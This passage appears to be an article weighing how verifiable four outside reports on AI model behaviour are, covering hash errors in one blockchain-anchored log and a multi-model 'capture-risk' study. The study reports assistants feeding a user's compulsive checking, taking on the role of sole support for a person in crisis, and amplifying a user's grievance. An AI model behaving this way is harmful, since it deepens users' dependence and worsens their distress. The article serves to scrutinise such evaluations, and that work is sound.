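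All this is strong evidence that the published log existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. Outsiders can't check the contents of the evidence files, because the document includes only their hashes. These files include screenshots, search results and comparisons between human and model decisions. The models appear in the log only as "LLM1" to "LLM4", so an outsider can't tell which products the author used.

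In some entries, the author describes the logging as retroactive. For example, a screenshot sealed on 1 July has 15 June in its file name, and nothing else supports the June date.

A stranger can find errors in the log just by counting digits. A SHA-256 value has 64 hexadecimal digits and a RIPEMD-160 value has 40. The log marks all of the following records as verifiable:

| Record | Digits in the SHA-256 field | Digits in the RIPEMD-160 field | Corrected later in the log? |
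|---|---|---|---|
| MVP1-SR048 | 63 | 40 | Yes |
| MVP1-SR050 | 62 | 40 | Yes |
| MVP1-SR051 | 40 | 64 | No |
| MVP1-SR053 | 63 | 40 | Yes |
| MVP1-SR055 | 64 | 40 | Yes |

Neither hash function can produce a value of the wrong length, so these errors must have occurred after hashing. In MVP1-SR051, the two values are probably swapped. Counting digits can't catch the error in MVP1-SR055's SHA-256 value, which has the right length but two digits in the wrong order.

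The author does disclose in the log that there were mismatches. The author introduced a program on 1 July 2025 that compares recorded hashes with the files on disk, and wrote in a correction entry that all mismatches "have now been corrected". The next entry lists four corrections but omits MVP1-SR051, and the anchoring prevented neither the mismatches nor this omission.

Readers can test the hashes further without seeing any evidence file. If the author followed the stated recipe, anyone can recompute each RIPEMD-160 value from its SHA-256 value alone. A short program could do this for all 32 records in a few seconds. It would catch swapped digits as well as missing ones, and show whether MVP1-SR051 really has its two values the wrong way round. It couldn't show that a hash belongs to the file named beside it.

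The document's checking instructions have flaws. One command refers to a PDF from a different record. The next has empty quotation marks where the reader should insert the first hash, so running it as printed gives the hash of an empty input, whatever the file. According to the instructions, any mismatch indicates that someone altered the file or that it is the wrong version, but a changed line ending would also cause a mismatch.

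The log is presented as proof of "by whom" something was published, but its evidence, a Bitcoin wallet address and some typed names, does not establish this. Whoever held the wallet's key could authorise transactions from that address, but anyone can type a name into a document. To connect the two, a named person would have to sign a statement with the wallet's key and also publish the address somewhere already known to be theirs, such as an employer's website. The document contains no such signature, and a signature alone would show only that the wallet's owner uses that name.

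Another claim, that three independent audits had verified the data, conflicts with the document itself, which lists two of the three reviewers' audits as "Pending post-broadcast". The third reviewer is the log's own author. A reader can find these problems in a few minutes, though cryptographic checks would not have revealed them.

### A study that others could rerun

The capture-risk study tested eight models from three companies in fourteen multi-turn scenarios. Its examples are assistants that feed a harmful habit or become someone's only source of help. In one scenario, every model fed a user's compulsive checking. In another, seven of the eight accepted the role of sole support for a person in crisis, under what the author calls strict scoring.

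Two failures appeared only in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which passed moral judgment on one side of a dispute based on very little information and amplified a user's grievance. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got the lowest rating on all three turns of the crisis scenario.

The author reports releasing the full report, scenarios, scoring rubric and raw run records on Zenodo, and the code and data on GitHub. If the release is as described, it would be by far the most useful of the four. The study's publisher, Threshold Signalworks, says its measurement tool, Driftwatch, records the inputs, outputs, model versions, timestamps and hashes of every evaluation, so that "Anyone can re-run and verify." That is a demanding standard, and an outsider would first need to check whether the release contains everything on that list. Until someone does, readers have only the author's word for what it contains.

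The publisher, Threshold Systems, has a commercial interest in this field. Its *Research programme* describes the research arm as separate from the company's paid tools and promises material that people can inspect and reuse without buying anything. If the release is complete, readers have less need to rely on that separation.

The crisis scenario is a good place to start because its three turns, with one run per model, give only 24 replies, which a reader can judge in less than an hour. The reader could score them with the rubric before looking at the author's verdicts, then again with a looser threshold, since the phrase "strict scoring" suggests that the number seven may depend on the threshold.

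The failures unique to Gemini 3.5 Flash need more caution, because the forum post doesn't give the number of runs. Suppose every model had the same 10% chance of a severe failure in each scenario, and the author ran each combination once. The chance that exactly one of the eight models fails in a given scenario would be

8 × 0.1 × 0.9^7 ≈ 0.38

Over fourteen scenarios, that makes about five failures that each appear in only one model. There is about a 75% chance that at least one model would have two or more of them. Two unique failures are therefore weak evidence of a real difference if they come from single runs. They would be much stronger evidence if the run records showed the same model failing repeatedly while the others didn't.

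Results shared by all or most models are harder to attribute to chance. If each of the eight models took on the sole-support role in only one run in ten, the probability that seven or more would do so in a single run each would be less than one in a million. A scoring error that affected all the models could still produce the result, which is another reason to begin with the crisis scenario.

An outsider with the scenarios and code could also rerun the tests. Ten runs of each combination would be enough to distinguish a model that always fails from one that never does. That makes 1,120 conversations, which a program could probably complete in an afternoon and, judging by the McGill audit, at little cost. The rerun should happen soon, because at least one of the eight models is a preview version.

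Even with a complete release, readers would have to trust the author's account of where the run records came from, unless the providers agreed to look up request identifiers. Readers can check whether all 112 combinations of scenario and model are included, but not whether the author left out trial runs or whole scenarios.

### The four publications against the seven claims

In the table, "checkable now" means that an outsider can test the claim with public material. "Checkable with access" means that an outsider could test it only if the author shared the necessary material. The entries for the capture-risk study assume that its release matches the author's description.

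| Claim | The Recursion Institute | *The Zero Response* | *Ordinal 08* | Capture-risk study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Checkable with access, for the e-mails | Checkable now, from the deposit date | Checkable now for the log, with access for the evidence files | Checkable now, from the deposit date |
| Integrity | Checkable with access, for the e-mails | Checkable now, since the deposit | Checkable now for the log, with access for the evidence files | Checkable now, since the deposit |
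| Origin | Not checkable | Not checkable, unless the file has share links | Not checkable | Not checkable |
| Completeness | Not checkable | Not checkable | Not checkable; three record numbers are missing | Checkable now for the 112 combinations, but not for unlisted runs |
| Scoring | Checkable with access | Checkable now | Checkable with access | Checkable now |
| Frequency | No rate given | Checkable now, on current models | No rate given | Checkable now, while the models remain available |
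| Interpretation | Checkable with access | Checkable now | Checkable now, for the claim of three audits | Checkable now |

None of the four reports gives outsiders good evidence of origin, which sceptical readers are likely to doubt first. The elaborate anchoring of *Ordinal 08* strengthens only its first two rows, and for most purposes a plain Zenodo deposit would strengthen them nearly as much. Releasing the outputs and the scoring rule helps more, because readers can then disagree with the author about specific replies.

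The completeness row would be the easiest to improve. In *Ordinal 08*, the record numbers run from 48 to 82 but skip 57, 58 and 76. There may be an ordinary reason, such as entries that belong to another part of the project, and the report could explain it in one line. Readers can notice the gaps only because the records are numbered. Numbered lists would help readers of the other three reports spot missing records too.

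### Outside checks so far

Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun or re-scoring of the capture-risk study. Its author posted the Gemini results where Google's staff could see them and asked for corrections, but the forum thread shows no reply from the company. A search for *The Zero Response* by name finds only its author's own records. *Ordinal 08* lists two outside reviews as still to come.

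The Recursion Institute's page is the only one of the four to present a developer's response, and that response comes from the institute's own redacted copies of e-mails. OpenAI could settle what it wrote by publicly confirming or disputing them. A journalist or researcher with access to the raw messages could also check the signatures and publish the result, including which domain signed each message and whether the redactions changed its meaning.

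Readers can't assume that someone has already examined a report because it is public. The digit counts in *Ordinal 08* take only minutes to check, yet the error in MVP1-SR051 remained after the author's own correction and went onto the blockchain with the rest of the log. The lack of outside checks isn't evidence that any of these reports is wrong, since rerunning somebody else's test brings little credit and developers receive far more complaints than they answer.
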